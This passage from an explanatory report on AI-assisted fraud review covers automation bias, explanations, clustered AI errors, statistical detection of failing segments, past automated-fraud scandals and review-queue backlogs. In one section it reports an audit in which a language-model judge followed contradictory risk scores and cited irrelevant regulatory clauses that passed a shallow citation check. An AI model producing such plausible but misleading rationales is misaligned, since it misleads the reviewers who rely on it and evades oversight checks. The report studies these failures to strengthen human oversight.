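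In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 British adults to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no help, while others saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The recommendations did not significantly change accuracy or sensitivity, but they lowered the criterion, which is the amount of evidence people needed before saying that the theme was present. The criterion fell by 0.19 with a recommendation alone and by 0.34 with a recommendation and an explanation.

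Their criterion applies to the case itself, unlike the one in the table, which applies to the AI's advice. In fraud review, it would be how much evidence an analyst needs before calling an order fraudulent. An analyst who began to need less evidence would agree with more of the AI's blocks and override more of its approvals. Benk and Miller also tested a tool that helped people explore the evidence without recommending an answer. People using it had about the same criterion as people without AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation. The participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so the size of the effect may not carry over to fraud analysts.

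### A fraud score in front of professional analysts

The experiment at the online merchant, by Amarasinghe and colleagues, is much closer to real fraud review. The merchant's three analysts judged past transactions from the review band, with the same options they have in their normal work. The researchers compared seven conditions, with 500 transactions in each.

In the first condition, the analysts saw only the transaction data. In the second, they also saw the model's fraud score. In the other five, they also saw an explanation of the score, which listed six features, coloured red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it. Three of these explanations came from the established methods TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME. The last two were controls, one listing randomly chosen features and the other listing irrelevant details, such as the last two digits of the transaction number.

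| What analysts saw | Mean time (seconds) | Escalated | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Good orders rejected | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 79.2 | 5.9% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.3 | 2.2% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 8.9% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 67.3 | 3.2% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 65.6 | 2.8% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 10.0% |
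| Score and LIME | 57.7 | 2.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 11.6% |
| Score and random features | 56.3 | 1.2% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 62.2 | 1.6% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 9.7% |

The last column gives the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned. With the score, the analysts were significantly faster and more accurate, and escalated significantly fewer cases. The researchers counted a difference as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. But the analysts caught only about half of the fraud. They were more accurate because they rejected fewer good orders. Missed frauds cost the merchant far more than rejected good orders, so the monetary loss did not fall significantly.

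Most of the time saving came from the drop in escalations. The mean time includes ten minutes for each escalation, so a drop of 3.7 percentage points in the escalation rate accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. The time analysts spent on their own work fell only from about 44 seconds to 38. With the score, they said they were sure of their decision in 24% of cases, up from 12% without it, even though they were no better at catching fraud. The researchers suggest that the model picks up the same signals as the analysts, so the score helps analysts reach the same conclusion sooner.

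Some of the improvement with the score could be due to practice, because every analyst saw the data alone first, then the score, then the explanations. With only three analysts, the researchers could not give different people different conditions.

An earlier experiment with the same three analysts had a less favourable result. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) found that the score cut mean decision time from 59.5 to 44.6 seconds but lowered accuracy from 62% to 51%. Adding explanations raised accuracy to between 57% and 60%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

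The researchers had selected the transactions so that half were fraudulent, compared with about 15% in the analysts' normal work. The analysts approved most orders, as they would at work, and so missed much of the fraud. This explains why accuracy was low overall, but not why the score made it worse. Applying the error rates from the earlier study to a band with 15% fraud gives an accuracy of about 77% without the score and 72% with it.

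The drop in accuracy may have been partly chance. Jesus and colleagues used only 200 transactions in each of the first two conditions, and the drop had a p-value of 0.08, which is below their threshold of 0.10 but above the more common 0.05. The analysts also had no option to escalate. The later study deserves more weight because it used more cases and a realistic share of fraud. Still, the only effect found in both experiments is that the score makes analysts faster.

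The two experiments show how a typical score affected the average decision, but they did not measure the catch rate, which is how often analysts notice a plainly wrong recommendation. The analysts saw real scores without recommended actions, and the researchers planted no errors. Measuring the catch rate requires seeded cases, which are test cases with known answers placed in the normal queue.

*AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Bagashvili, 2025), a master's dissertation, reports a trial with 52 anti-money-laundering staff at a bank in Georgia. They finished tasks in 13.8 minutes with a language model and 28.5 minutes without one, with accuracy of 84% and 78% respectively. But the dissertation describes the trial's design inconsistently. According to the abstract, separate AI and manual groups did five tasks, while according to the methods chapter, everyone did four, two with AI and two without.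 The analysis also treats 104 pairs of results from 52 people as independent. The time saving is large enough that some of it may well be real, but the small difference in accuracy is not reliable. The trial planted no AI errors, so it did not test for automation bias.

### Explanations as a remedy

In the merchant experiment, explaining the recommendations did more to raise analysts' confidence than to help them spot bad recommendations. Analysts said they were sure of their decision in 27% to 36% of cases with the three established explanation methods, compared with 24% with the score alone. They also took 6 to 16 seconds longer on average, and the slowdown was significant for TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. The explanations came in later stages, when practice should have made analysts faster, so the order of the stages is unlikely to explain the delay.

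None of the three methods significantly changed accuracy, the share of fraud caught or the money lost. The analysts did catch less fraud in every condition with an explanation (30% to 41%) than without one (49%). Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the experiment could easily have missed a real decline of that size.

The analysts noticed when an explanation was poor. They rated the random and irrelevant lists much lower and felt less sure of their decisions, but they did not escalate more cases. In interviews, one analyst described ignoring explanations that made no sense, while another double-checked them. The analysts wanted explanations they could easily verify against the rest of the data, and a record of how accurate past explanations had been.

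*Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations reduce over-reliance on AI when checking its answer is easier than doing the task alone. An analyst can check "the delivery address was added to this account 20 minutes ago" in seconds if the explanation links to the record. If the explanation is only "unusual spending pattern", the analyst has to either do the whole investigation or accept the recommendation without checking it.

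The merchant's lists of features are much simpler than the written rationales AI agents now produce. A fluent rationale may be more persuasive to an analyst than a list without being more reliable. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* reports that a coherent rationale for departing from the scoring model's answer led to misplaced confidence and did not indicate better judgement. The paper proposes that researchers measure people's reliance on an AI's answer separately from their reliance on its explanation. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations are often not enough to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias, and that getting people to check for themselves is more promising.

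### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

One way to make people think for themselves is to hide the recommendation until they have recorded a decision. This is an example of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people cannot simply accept the first answer. According to *Trusting the Tool*, research has found that deciding first reduces over-reliance on AI.

Recording an analyst's decision before showing the AI's recommendation makes the AI's influence visible. If the analyst first chooses "block", then switches to "approve" after seeing the AI recommend it, the AI has clearly had an effect. If the analyst had already chosen "approve", the final agreement doesn't show whether the analyst relies on the AI, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out.

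The method has drawbacks. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks can take up scarce time, become a ritual or make people more attached to a mistaken first view. An analyst who expects to see the AI's answer in a moment may enter any first decision just to reveal it. A fraud team could limit these problems by asking for a first decision in a small random share of cases. On the invented team, 5% would be 36 cases a day. After a few weeks, the manager could roughly estimate how often analysts change their minds and, once the outcomes were known, whether they were right to.

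People who have already formed a view can resist good AI advice as well as bad. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest, but not payment fraud. When people initially disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong.

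### Using a second person to break ties

Berger and colleagues compared this kind of advice with a procedure in which nobody sees the AI's answer. A person and the AI judge the case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, decides between them. The researchers simulated this procedure by combining the AI's answers with decisions people had made without help.

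The tie-breaker procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. Its advantage came from cases where the AI was right. In those cases, the second person sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements, while people who received advice changed their minds about half as often. The procedure did worse when the AI was wrong, because the second person rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received advice. Cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too, so a second opinion is not fully independent even if nobody has seen the AI's answer.

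The procedure still increased the number of correct decisions overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. Of all cases, 21% were disagreements in which the AI was right and about 13% were disagreements in which it was wrong. The tie-breaker therefore gained about 8 correct decisions per 100 cases and lost about 4. With a much less accurate AI, it could lose more correct decisions than it gained.

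People did better with the tie-breaker than with AI advice if the second person was an average or strong performer, but worse if that person was a weak one. The merchant already does something similar by escalating uncertain cases to a senior analyst. With the tie-breaker, a case would go to a second review when the first analyst disagreed with the AI, rather than when the first analyst was unsure.

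The main obstacle for a busy fraud team is the extra work. People and the AI disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Even at 22%, second reviews would add 158 cases to the invented team's 720 a day, well over its capacity of 800. The team could limit the procedure to large payments or a random sample. The first analyst would also have to work from the original records, because a summary written by the AI would reintroduce its influence. Working from the records would lose much of the time that AI agents save.

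### When accepting more advice improves accuracy

Berger and colleagues' results suggest that people sometimes accept too little advice. Whether they should accept more depends on who is more likely to be right when they disagree. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share e of cases and an analyst working alone is right in a share p. If each case has two possible answers and their errors are independent, then:

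- the AI is right and the analyst wrong in (1 − e)(1 − p) of cases
- the analyst is right and the AI wrong in e·p of cases

When the AI is more accurate than the unaided analyst, it is right in most of their disagreements. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the analyst is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, they disagree in 26 of every 100 cases, and the AI is right in 18 of those. An analyst who adopted the AI's answer as rarely as the people in Berger and colleagues' data would be right about 85% of the time, compared with 90% for an analyst who accepted every recommendation.

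This analyst would do better still by learning to tell which recommendations are wrong. Accepting every recommendation can never do better than the AI alone, because it lets through all of the AI's mistakes. The calculation also treats all errors as equally costly. If the AI makes fewer mistakes than the analyst but misses more frauds, following it more often could increase accuracy and still lose money.

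The comparison can also differ by type of case. An AI may be more accurate than analysts on ordinary card payments but less accurate on long-standing customers whose habits have changed. Telling analysts to "trust the AI more" would then help with the first group and cause mistakes in the second. Before giving that advice, a manager would need to know how accurate analysts are without the AI on each type of case. The manager can measure this by having analysts record a decision before they see the AI's answer.

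## When AI misclassifications come in clusters

An AI's errors often share a cause, so they come in clusters of similar cases misclassified in the same way. For example, an AI that is wrong in 10% of all cases may be wrong in 3% of ordinary card payments and 60% of orders from one country. A cluster can seriously harm one group of customers while barely changing the team's overall override rate. If analysts accept the wrong recommendations, the rate may not change at all.

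### Why errors share a cause

Faulty data is the simplest cause. Suppose a supplier changes the format of its address records, and the triage system starts treating every foreign postcode as missing. If missing postcodes used to be a sign of fraud, the AI will recommend blocking many good orders from abroad. Zamir lists data-quality problems and changes in a database's layout among the reasons an AI agent's output may shift in one segment, a group of cases that share a trait such as country or card type. He advises a team to investigate if an agent starts labelling 40% more events as fraud in a segment that has had no new attacks.

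The customers may also change while the data stay sound. If an online shop starts selling to students, many of its new customers will have new cards, share an address with strangers and order late at night. A model trained on the shop's earlier customers may give all of them high fraud scores.

A new fraud method usually causes wrong approvals instead, because the model's training data contain no examples of it. *FRAUDGUESS* (Cordeiro, Lee and Faloutsos, 2025) describes one such method in card payments at an unnamed financial institution. One card had made 66 payments, mostly of $0.99 to the same small merchant, about three minutes apart. The institution had considered the payments honest and confirmed the fraud only after the researchers' tool flagged them. Tens of other cards showed a similar pattern of repeated amounts at regular intervals.

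Wrong labels can make a cluster of misclassifications last. Zamir gives the example of an agent that groups related cases and mistakenly links some honest customers to a fraud ring, so they get the same verdict as the rest of the ring. If the team retrains its model on those verdicts, the model will give high fraud scores to other people who resemble these customers. Selective labels make this hard to undo, because each honest payment that the team blocks and records as fraud adds another wrong label to the next round of training.

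### One score behind several opinions

Errors can also spread from one component of a triage system to the rest. An analyst may receive a case with a high risk score, a verdict from a language model, a written rationale and a citation of the relevant rule. If the last three all depend on the score, the analyst has only one independent reason to act, even though there appear to be four, and a wrong score makes all four wrong.

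Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Makes the Decision?*, audited a system of this kind in November 2026. It monitored Bitcoin transactions for money laundering, not fraud, and worked in several steps:

1. One model scored each transaction, and another scored the wallets (Bitcoin accounts) linked to it.
2. An AI agent gathered evidence, and a second agent retrieved clauses from financial regulations.
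3. A language model, the "judge", gave a verdict and cited the clauses.
4. A gate cancelled the judge's flag if the clauses did not support it.
5. A fixed rule flagged the transaction anyway if any linked wallet scored at least 0.90.

The researchers ran 120 cases through the system, switching components on and off in every combination. They then calculated each component's Shapley value, the average amount it changed the chance of a flag. The system flagged cases 58.7% of the time, and the wallet rule contributed 55.4 percentage points of that, or about 94%. The judge added 11.9 points, all from false alarms on legitimate transactions, and the gate removed 8.7 by cancelling most of those false alarms. An analyst reading the judge's rationale would have learned very little about why the system flagged a case.

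The wallet rule also distinguished poorly between illicit and legitimate transactions. On a separate set of cases, the system flagged 12 of 26 illicit transactions and 18 of 48 legitimate ones, a difference that could easily be chance. All 30 flags came from the rule, so one wrong wallet score would put a flag on every transaction linked to that wallet.

To see what the judge relied on, the researchers gave it the same evidence twice, once with a risk score of 0.10 and once with 0.90. On real transactions, its verdict followed the score every time. That is partly reasonable, because the dataset hides what the transactions' features mean, so the judge had little else to use. But when the researchers wrote cases with plain facts and attached scores that contradicted them, the judge followed the wrong score in 96% of calls. The system's instructions encouraged this by telling the judge to match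 its verdict to the risk level. With neutral instructions, the score still changed about half of its verdicts on the written cases.

The judge's citations did not protect against errors. When the researchers replaced the clauses in these cases with clauses about other kinds of laundering and hid the score, the judge still flagged 90% of the violations, down from 100% with the right clauses. In 50 of 123 flags, it quoted an irrelevant clause word for word. These quotations all passed the system's citation check, which tested only whether the text existed.

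Hiding the score from the judge did not make it independent either, because the agent that gathered the evidence had seen the score and searched differently as a result. Wallet lookup counts and similar traces were enough to tell a high-scoring case from a low-scoring one about 80% of the time.

The audit also found that the server had been silently cutting off long prompts in early runs. When the researchers reproduced this fault on the 120 cases, the judge gave no verdict in 70% of them, but the wallet rule kept producing flags, so the system still appeared to work.

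The audit's percentages are a weak guide to current products because the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, and only eight of the 120 transactions were illicit. A much larger model from the same family followed the contradictory score in only 16% of calls, and today's best models may well do better. The audit's method is more widely useful. A fraud team can change the score on a few dozen test cases without changing the evidence, and see whether the recommendation and rationale change too. It can also record which component triggered each flag, so it can later find every case a faulty component affected.

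### A failing segment inside a normal total

The invented team receives 720 alerts a day, and 36 of them (5%) come from one segment, say orders from a country where the company has just started selling. The AI error rate in that segment rises from 10% to 60%. Everything else stays the same, including the analysts' catch rate of 82% and wrong-override rate of 2%. The override formula then gives an override rate for the segment of 0.6 × 0.82 + 0.4 × 0.02, or 50%.

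| | Normal day | After the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations in the segment | 4 | 22 |
| Overrides in the segment | 4 | 18 |
| Segment override rate | 10% | 50% |
| Overrides across the whole team | 72 | 86 |
| Team override rate | 10% | 12% |

If the AI made its errors independently at the usual 10% rate, 22 or more of the 36 recommendations would be wrong on fewer than one day in a trillion. The errors must have a common cause, but it barely shows in the team's total. Chance alone moves the daily total between about 56 and 88 overrides, so 86 would look high but normal. In the segment, the count exceeds 8 by chance on fewer than one day in 100, so a manager looking at that segment would notice 18 overrides at once.

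### How to find the segment

The manager does not know in advance where the fault will be, but watching every segment can produce too many false alarms. Suppose the team splits its alerts in ten ways, such as by country, device and type of card, and each split has 20 segments of 36 alerts, which gives 200 override rates to check every day. If an alarm goes off at 8 overrides, a healthy segment would trigger it on only about 2.4% of days. Across 200 segments, that is still about five false alarms on a normal day, and the manager would soon stop reading them.

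The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a day below 5%, each of the 200 tests may have at most a 0.025% chance of one. This raises the threshold from 8 overrides to 12, and the failing segment would still cross it nearly every day. Controlling the false discovery rate is a less strict correction that limits the share of alarms that are false. It suits a team that has time to check a few segments each day.

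The stricter threshold can miss smaller faults. If the AI error rate in the segment rose only to 30%, the analysts would make about 9 overrides a day there, too few to set off the alarm on most days. But over five days they would make about 47 overrides where 18 is normal, easily enough to set off an equally strict weekly alarm. It therefore makes sense to run a daily check for sudden failures and a weekly one for slower or milder ones.

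A fault may not match any segment on the manager's list. It might affect only orders from one country, paid with one type of card, since Tuesday afternoon. Scan statistics, which epidemiologists use to find outbreaks of disease, can search for such combinations. A program goes through many overlapping groups of cases and gives each group that has more overrides than expected a score:

score = x·ln(x/m) + (n − x)·ln[(n − x)/(n − m)]

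Here x is the number of overrides in the group, n is the total number of overrides, and m is the number the group would have if overrides were equally common everywhere. For the failing segment, x is 18, n is 86 and m is 4.3, which gives a score of 13.3. A segment with 5 overrides would score less than 0.1.

The program then shuffles the 86 overrides at random among the 720 alerts, perhaps 999 times, and records the highest score that any group reaches in each shuffle. If the real score is higher than all of these, chance would produce such a strong cluster no more than about once in 1,000 days. Because the program searches the same groups in every shuffle, this comparison corrects for the number of groups. It assumes that all cases normally have the same override rate. If they don't, the program should calculate m from each group's own history, or it will keep finding groups that always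 have many overrides for good reasons.

Reason codes can reveal a cluster even when the misclassified orders share no obvious segment. If analysts normally choose "customer's address is valid" three times a day and suddenly choose it 17 times, the address data are probably at fault, whichever countries the orders came from. This only works if analysts choose specific codes rather than "other".

A team can also connect cases that share a device, address, merchant or wallet, then look for connected groups with many overrides. Cordeiro and colleagues' tool helps people find clusters without using overrides. It plots cards by features such as the number of payments, different amounts and different intervals between payments, and a person circles the groups that stand out. The researchers found three unusual patterns this way. The institution's experts judged two of them fraudulent or highly suspicious,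 but not the third, so someone still needs to look at the cases in an unusual cluster.

A cluster of overrides doesn't prove that the AI is at fault, because the analysts may have become too suspicious of one segment. If the AI is at fault, the team can look for the cause by comparing when the overrides began to rise with the dates of software updates, new data suppliers and product launches.

### Clusters that analysts accept

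All the methods based on overrides fail if analysts do not notice the errors. Suppose the AI error rate in the segment again rises to 60%, but the analysts catch only 15% of these mistakes. They still make about 4 overrides a day there, as they did before the fault, so the override charts show no change. The number of wrong recommendations they accept rises from less than one a day to about 18.

Analysts are quite likely to miss a cluster of misclassifications when the cause is faulty data, because they often see the same data as the AI. If the screen shows no postcode, a recommendation to block the order for lacking one looks correct. The errors most likely to come in clusters may therefore be among those analysts are least likely to catch.

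A manager can still notice a change in the AI's recommendations, whether or not reviewers have overridden any of them. For example, the AI might go from recommending blocks on a quarter of the orders in a segment to recommending them on three quarters. But a real wave of fraud could cause the same change, and some faults replace one kind of error with another without changing the totals.

Otherwise the evidence must come from outside the review. Customers may complain, a senior colleague or court may reverse decisions, or the team may find the errors in a random audit. An audit finds small clusters faster if it takes some cases from every segment. Five or six of every ten accepted recommendations from the failing segment would be wrong, whereas ten from a healthy segment would usually contain no errors.

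Complaints are slower. Zamir describes an honest customer whose account an AI agent wrongly labelled as fraudulent, and who calls weeks later because the account is frozen. Three large US cases show how long a cluster can last when an organisation depends on such customers to report it. The cases concern older automated systems, and the public records don't show that any of these used machine learning. They show how organisations miss clusters of errors, but they aren't evidence of how often modern AI makes them.

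### Michigan's unemployment-fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to find fraud in unemployment claims. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS followed "logic trees", or fixed sequences of yes-or-no rules. When an employer's wage records did not match a person's claim, the system automatically sent the person a questionnaire. Anyone who failed to answer within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, could receive a default finding of fraud.

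The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The results are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

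The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). A reversal did not always mean the person had been entitled to the money. The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud.

Findings with staff involvement were wrong about half as often, but this does not prove that the staff halved the error rate, because the agency did not choose at random which cases to refer. If it referred the more suspicious cases, those findings would have been reversed less often even if the staff had contributed nothing. It is also unclear how much checking the staff did. The court noted that the system showed human involvement only if an employee had edited the file, so someone who read it carefully and agreed might have left no trace.

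The error rate was very high even with staff involved, at 44%, and many of the errors had the same cause. Partway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported on 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement. The agency had reversed 6,872 of them, and 72% of the reversals involved wages that it had averaged over a whole quarter.

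In an invented example, a woman earns $1,040 a week for five weeks, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight weeks of the quarter. Her employer reports $5,200 for the quarter. Averaged over 13 weeks, this is $400 a week, so she appears to have been working the whole time she claimed benefits. An investigator who saw only the averaged wages would probably have agreed that she had lied. To discover the mistake, the investigator would have needed weekly figures from the employer, which the agency said were often hard to get.

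Appeals revealed only a small part of the problem. By the agency's count, people had resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the period through appeals, about 7% of all the findings. Those who did object could wait months for a correction. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), one man protested after receiving a bill for $19,910 in December 2014. The agency took his tax refund the following June and did not cancel the finding until September.

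The district court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* records that the director switched off the automatic decisions around August 2015, after the agency's staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. By then, the system had been running for nearly two years. A senior official testified that he had earlier advised against the fraud rules and that nobody acted on his advice. In 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, as Carr (2024) recounts in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

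### Account freezes at two banks

The other two cases come from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator. Both banks settled without admitting or denying its findings.

The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) on Wells Fargo describes a practice that ran from at least 2011 to October 2016. An automated system flagged accounts with suspicious deposits "for employee review". If the bank then believed that a deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze all of the customer's accounts, including money unrelated to the deposit. The freezes affected more than a million customers, who lost access to their money for at least two weeks on average. The CFPB's announcement of the order called the system a "faulty automated filter", but neither document explains how the filter worked or how many of the deposits were legitimate.

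At least part of the fault lay in what the bank did after a deposit was flagged. An employee could correctly agree that the deposit was suspicious, and the customer would still lose access to a month's wages from another source. Override figures would not show this harm, so a reviewer has to check both whether the suspicion was right and whether the action was proportionate. The bank later began holding only the suspicious deposit where that was enough. The CFPB said that customer complaints helped it detect some of the bank's violations, but did not say whether these included the freezes.

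Bank of America replaced its investigations of fraud reports with an automated filter. The bank issued prepaid cards on which 12 states paid unemployment benefits, and during the pandemic many cardholders reported payments they had not made. At first, staff could compare locations, look at cash-machine footage or contact the cardholder. From 28 September 2020, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), the bank ran each report through a filter with three indicators. The CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million* describes the filter as "a simple set of flags". If a report met any one indicator, the bank rejected it and generally froze the account. It rejected about 188,000 reports with no further investigation.

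No analyst reviewed the filter's decisions, so there could be no overrides, but the bank could have tested the filter against its own earlier investigations. It ran the filter on more than 11,000 older reports from California that it had already investigated and paid, and the filter marked all of them for rejection. Some of the earlier investigations may have been wrong, but so many disagreements should have prompted the bank to recheck a sample. Instead, it took the money back. In an internal presentation that September, the bank had acknowledged that identifying fraud would require a detailed review of accounts, which it called "unmanageable" at such volumes.

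Complaints could not reveal the cluster of errors either. Cardholders had to report unauthorised payments by phone, and between September and December 2020 they waited over an hour on average to reach the team that accepted reports. Californians with frozen accounts generally had to prove their identity again through the state's benefits agency, which resolved only 1% of its calls in August 2020. Until March 2021, the only exception was for people in particular hardship whose complaint reached the bank's executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media. A bank that uses complaints to find clusters of errors should therefore also count the callers who hang up before anyone answers.

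## Why review queues miss their deadlines

Each case's arrival and decision times make a missed review deadline easy to spot, but the reason for it is harder to find. A team can fall behind because it has too many alerts or too few analysts. It can also fall behind because its analysts are catching more of the AI's mistakes, since overriding a recommendation usually takes longer than accepting it.

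### How waiting grows with the workload

The invented team's ten analysts spend an average of six minutes on each case. In queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, this average is called the mean service time. At the usual 90 alerts an hour, the analysts are busy 90% of the time, a share known as their utilisation.

Cases can have to wait even when the team has a tenth of its time to spare, because alerts arrive unevenly. Ten may come in one ten-minute period and 20 in the next, and analysts cannot save their free time from the first period for the second.

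The Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing, gives an estimate of the wait. If c analysts can each decide μ cases an hour, and λ alerts arrive each hour, then:

mean wait = C / (c·μ − λ)

The divisor, c·μ − λ, is the team's spare capacity in cases per hour. C is the chance that a new alert finds every analyst busy. With a = λ/μ, it is:

C = T / (S + T)

T = (a^c / c!) · c/(c − a)

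S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)!

For the invented team, c and μ are both 10. The share of cases that wait longer than t hours is C·e^(−(c·μ − λ)·t), which gives the last column of this table.

| Alerts an hour | Utilisation | Chance of having to wait | Mean wait | Cases waiting over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80% | 41% | 1.2 minutes | almost none |
| 90 | 90% | 67% | 4 minutes | 0.5% |
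| 95 | 95% | 83% | 10 minutes | 7% |
| 99 | 99% | 96% | 58 minutes | 58% |

Going from 80 to 90 alerts an hour adds about three minutes to the mean wait, while going from 95 to 99 adds 48 minutes. A manager who sees a four-minute wait at 90 alerts an hour could easily conclude that the team can take on 10% more, but that would leave it with almost no spare capacity.

When more than 100 alerts arrive an hour, the backlog grows without limit. At 105, the team falls five cases behind every hour, or 40 in an eight-hour day. After five days it has a backlog of 200 cases. If arrivals then return to 90 an hour, the team can clear only ten old cases an hour and needs 20 working hours to catch up.

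Little's law connects waiting time with the number of open cases:

L = λ·W

Here L is the mean number of cases in the system, λ is the arrival rate and W is the mean time a case spends there, including the review itself. At 90 alerts an hour, a case spends about ten minutes in the system, four waiting and six under review, so about 15 cases are open at any moment. A manager can also use the law to calculate the mean time from arrival to decision without timing any cases. If 45 cases are open on average and 90 arrive each hour, that time is half an hour. The law needs practically no extra assumptions, according to MathWorld, but the queue must be reasonably steady, so the law gives misleading answers while a backlog is growing.

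### Where the formula is too optimistic

The Erlang C formula makes stronger assumptions. Erlang for Excel's software manual, *Erlang C*, lists them: alerts arrive at random, service times follow an exponential distribution (many short cases and a few very long ones), the next free analyst takes the oldest case, and the queue can be any length. *Telephone Call Centers*, a research review by Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, describes traditional models of this sort as valuable but fundamentally limited.

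Random arrival means that one alert does not make another more likely. Fraud often breaks this assumption, because criminals who find a method that works will use it many times in quick succession. Suppose an attack sends the example team 60 extra alerts at the start of the day. The day's total is 780, an average of 97.5 an hour, which is still within the team's capacity. But the team can handle only ten extra cases an hour, so it needs six hours to clear the backlog. During the first hour, every new alert waits more than half an hour.

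Normal changes in alert volume over the day have a similar effect. If 70 alerts an hour arrive in the morning and 110 in the afternoon, the average is 90, yet the team ends the day about 40 cases behind.

Most fraud teams also put urgent cases first, which makes the other cases wait longer. If half of the invented team's 90 alerts an hour are urgent, those wait about 0.7 minutes on average, while the others wait 7.3. The overall mean is still four minutes, so a manager who looks only at that figure will miss that half the cases wait nearly twice that long.

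The formula can also overstate waits because it assumes exponential service times, which vary a great deal. If every case took exactly six minutes, the mean wait would be about half as long. The formula is therefore best for showing how quickly waits grow as utilisation nears 100%. A team that wants to predict its own waits should compare the formula's results with its records.

### How overrides create delay

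Accepting a recommendation can take a few clicks, but overriding one may require an analyst to phone the customer, look up more records and write down a reason. At the merchant described earlier, the researchers counted ten minutes for each escalation, while analysts spent less than a minute on their own part of an average case.

Suppose that on the invented team, accepting takes 5 minutes and overriding takes 15. If O is the override rate, the mean service time is 5 + 10·O minutes. With 90 alerts an hour, this gives:

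| Override rate | Mean service time | Utilisation | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 minutes | 90% | 4 minutes |
| 15% | 6.5 minutes | 97.5% | 24 minutes |
| 20% | 7 minutes | 105% | grows without limit |

The team reaches its limit at an override rate of 16.7%. At 20%, it can decide only about 686 of the day's 720 cases, so the backlog grows by about 34 a day, even though the number of alerts hasn't risen and reviewers aren't taking longer on either kind of case.

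A worse AI could easily cause a review team to miss its deadlines. If the AI's error rate rises from 10% to 22.5% and analysts still catch 82% of the errors, the override rate doubles to 20%. The team then misses its deadlines because its analysts are correcting the AI's mistakes, and it would have met every deadline if they had not noticed them.

To find out why a team has fallen behind, a manager can compare four figures with those from an earlier, normal period: alerts arriving per hour, analysts on duty, the override rate, and the mean service time, measured separately for accepted and overridden recommendations. If only arrivals have risen, the team needs more people or fewer alerts. If the override rate has risen but service times have not changed, the manager should have someone recheck a random sample of the overrides to see whether the AI has become worse or analysts have become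 too suspicious of it. If both service times have risen, the cases may be harder or the analysts more tired. If all four figures look normal for the day as a whole, comparing them by hour may show that alerts arrive when too few analysts are on duty.

### From backlog to hurried review

An analyst with a long queue can save ten minutes by accepting a recommendation instead of overriding it. The analyst may skip the phone call that would have shown the AI was wrong, so the standard of review can fall without anyone deciding to lower it.

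Suppose the invented team, overloaded at 144 overrides a day, goes back to 72. Its utilisation returns to 90% and it starts to meet its deadlines again. But most of the overrides it no longer makes had corrected wrong recommendations. If analysts still wrongly override 2% of correct recommendations, they now catch 38% of the wrong ones instead of 82%, and accept 101 wrong recommendations a day instead of 29.

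Some of those 72 extra mistakes will come back as complaints, disputes or reopened cases. The team saved 720 minutes a day by avoiding 72 overrides. If a third of the mistakes come back and each takes half an hour to fix, the rework uses up all 720 minutes. If more than a third come back, the team has more work than before it began to hurry, which gives it a reason to hurry again.

The rework also arrives late, because chargebacks and complaints can take weeks. Meanwhile, the queue is short, the override rate is back to its usual 10%, and the manager can reasonably believe the problem is over. Overtime would avoid this delayed rework, although long shifts can make analysts slower and less accurate.

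### The backlogs at Coinbase and Block

The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) has acted against two companies with very large backlogs. Both cases concerned monitoring for money laundering, not fraud review, but the work is similar because software flags a transaction and a person decides whether it is suspicious.

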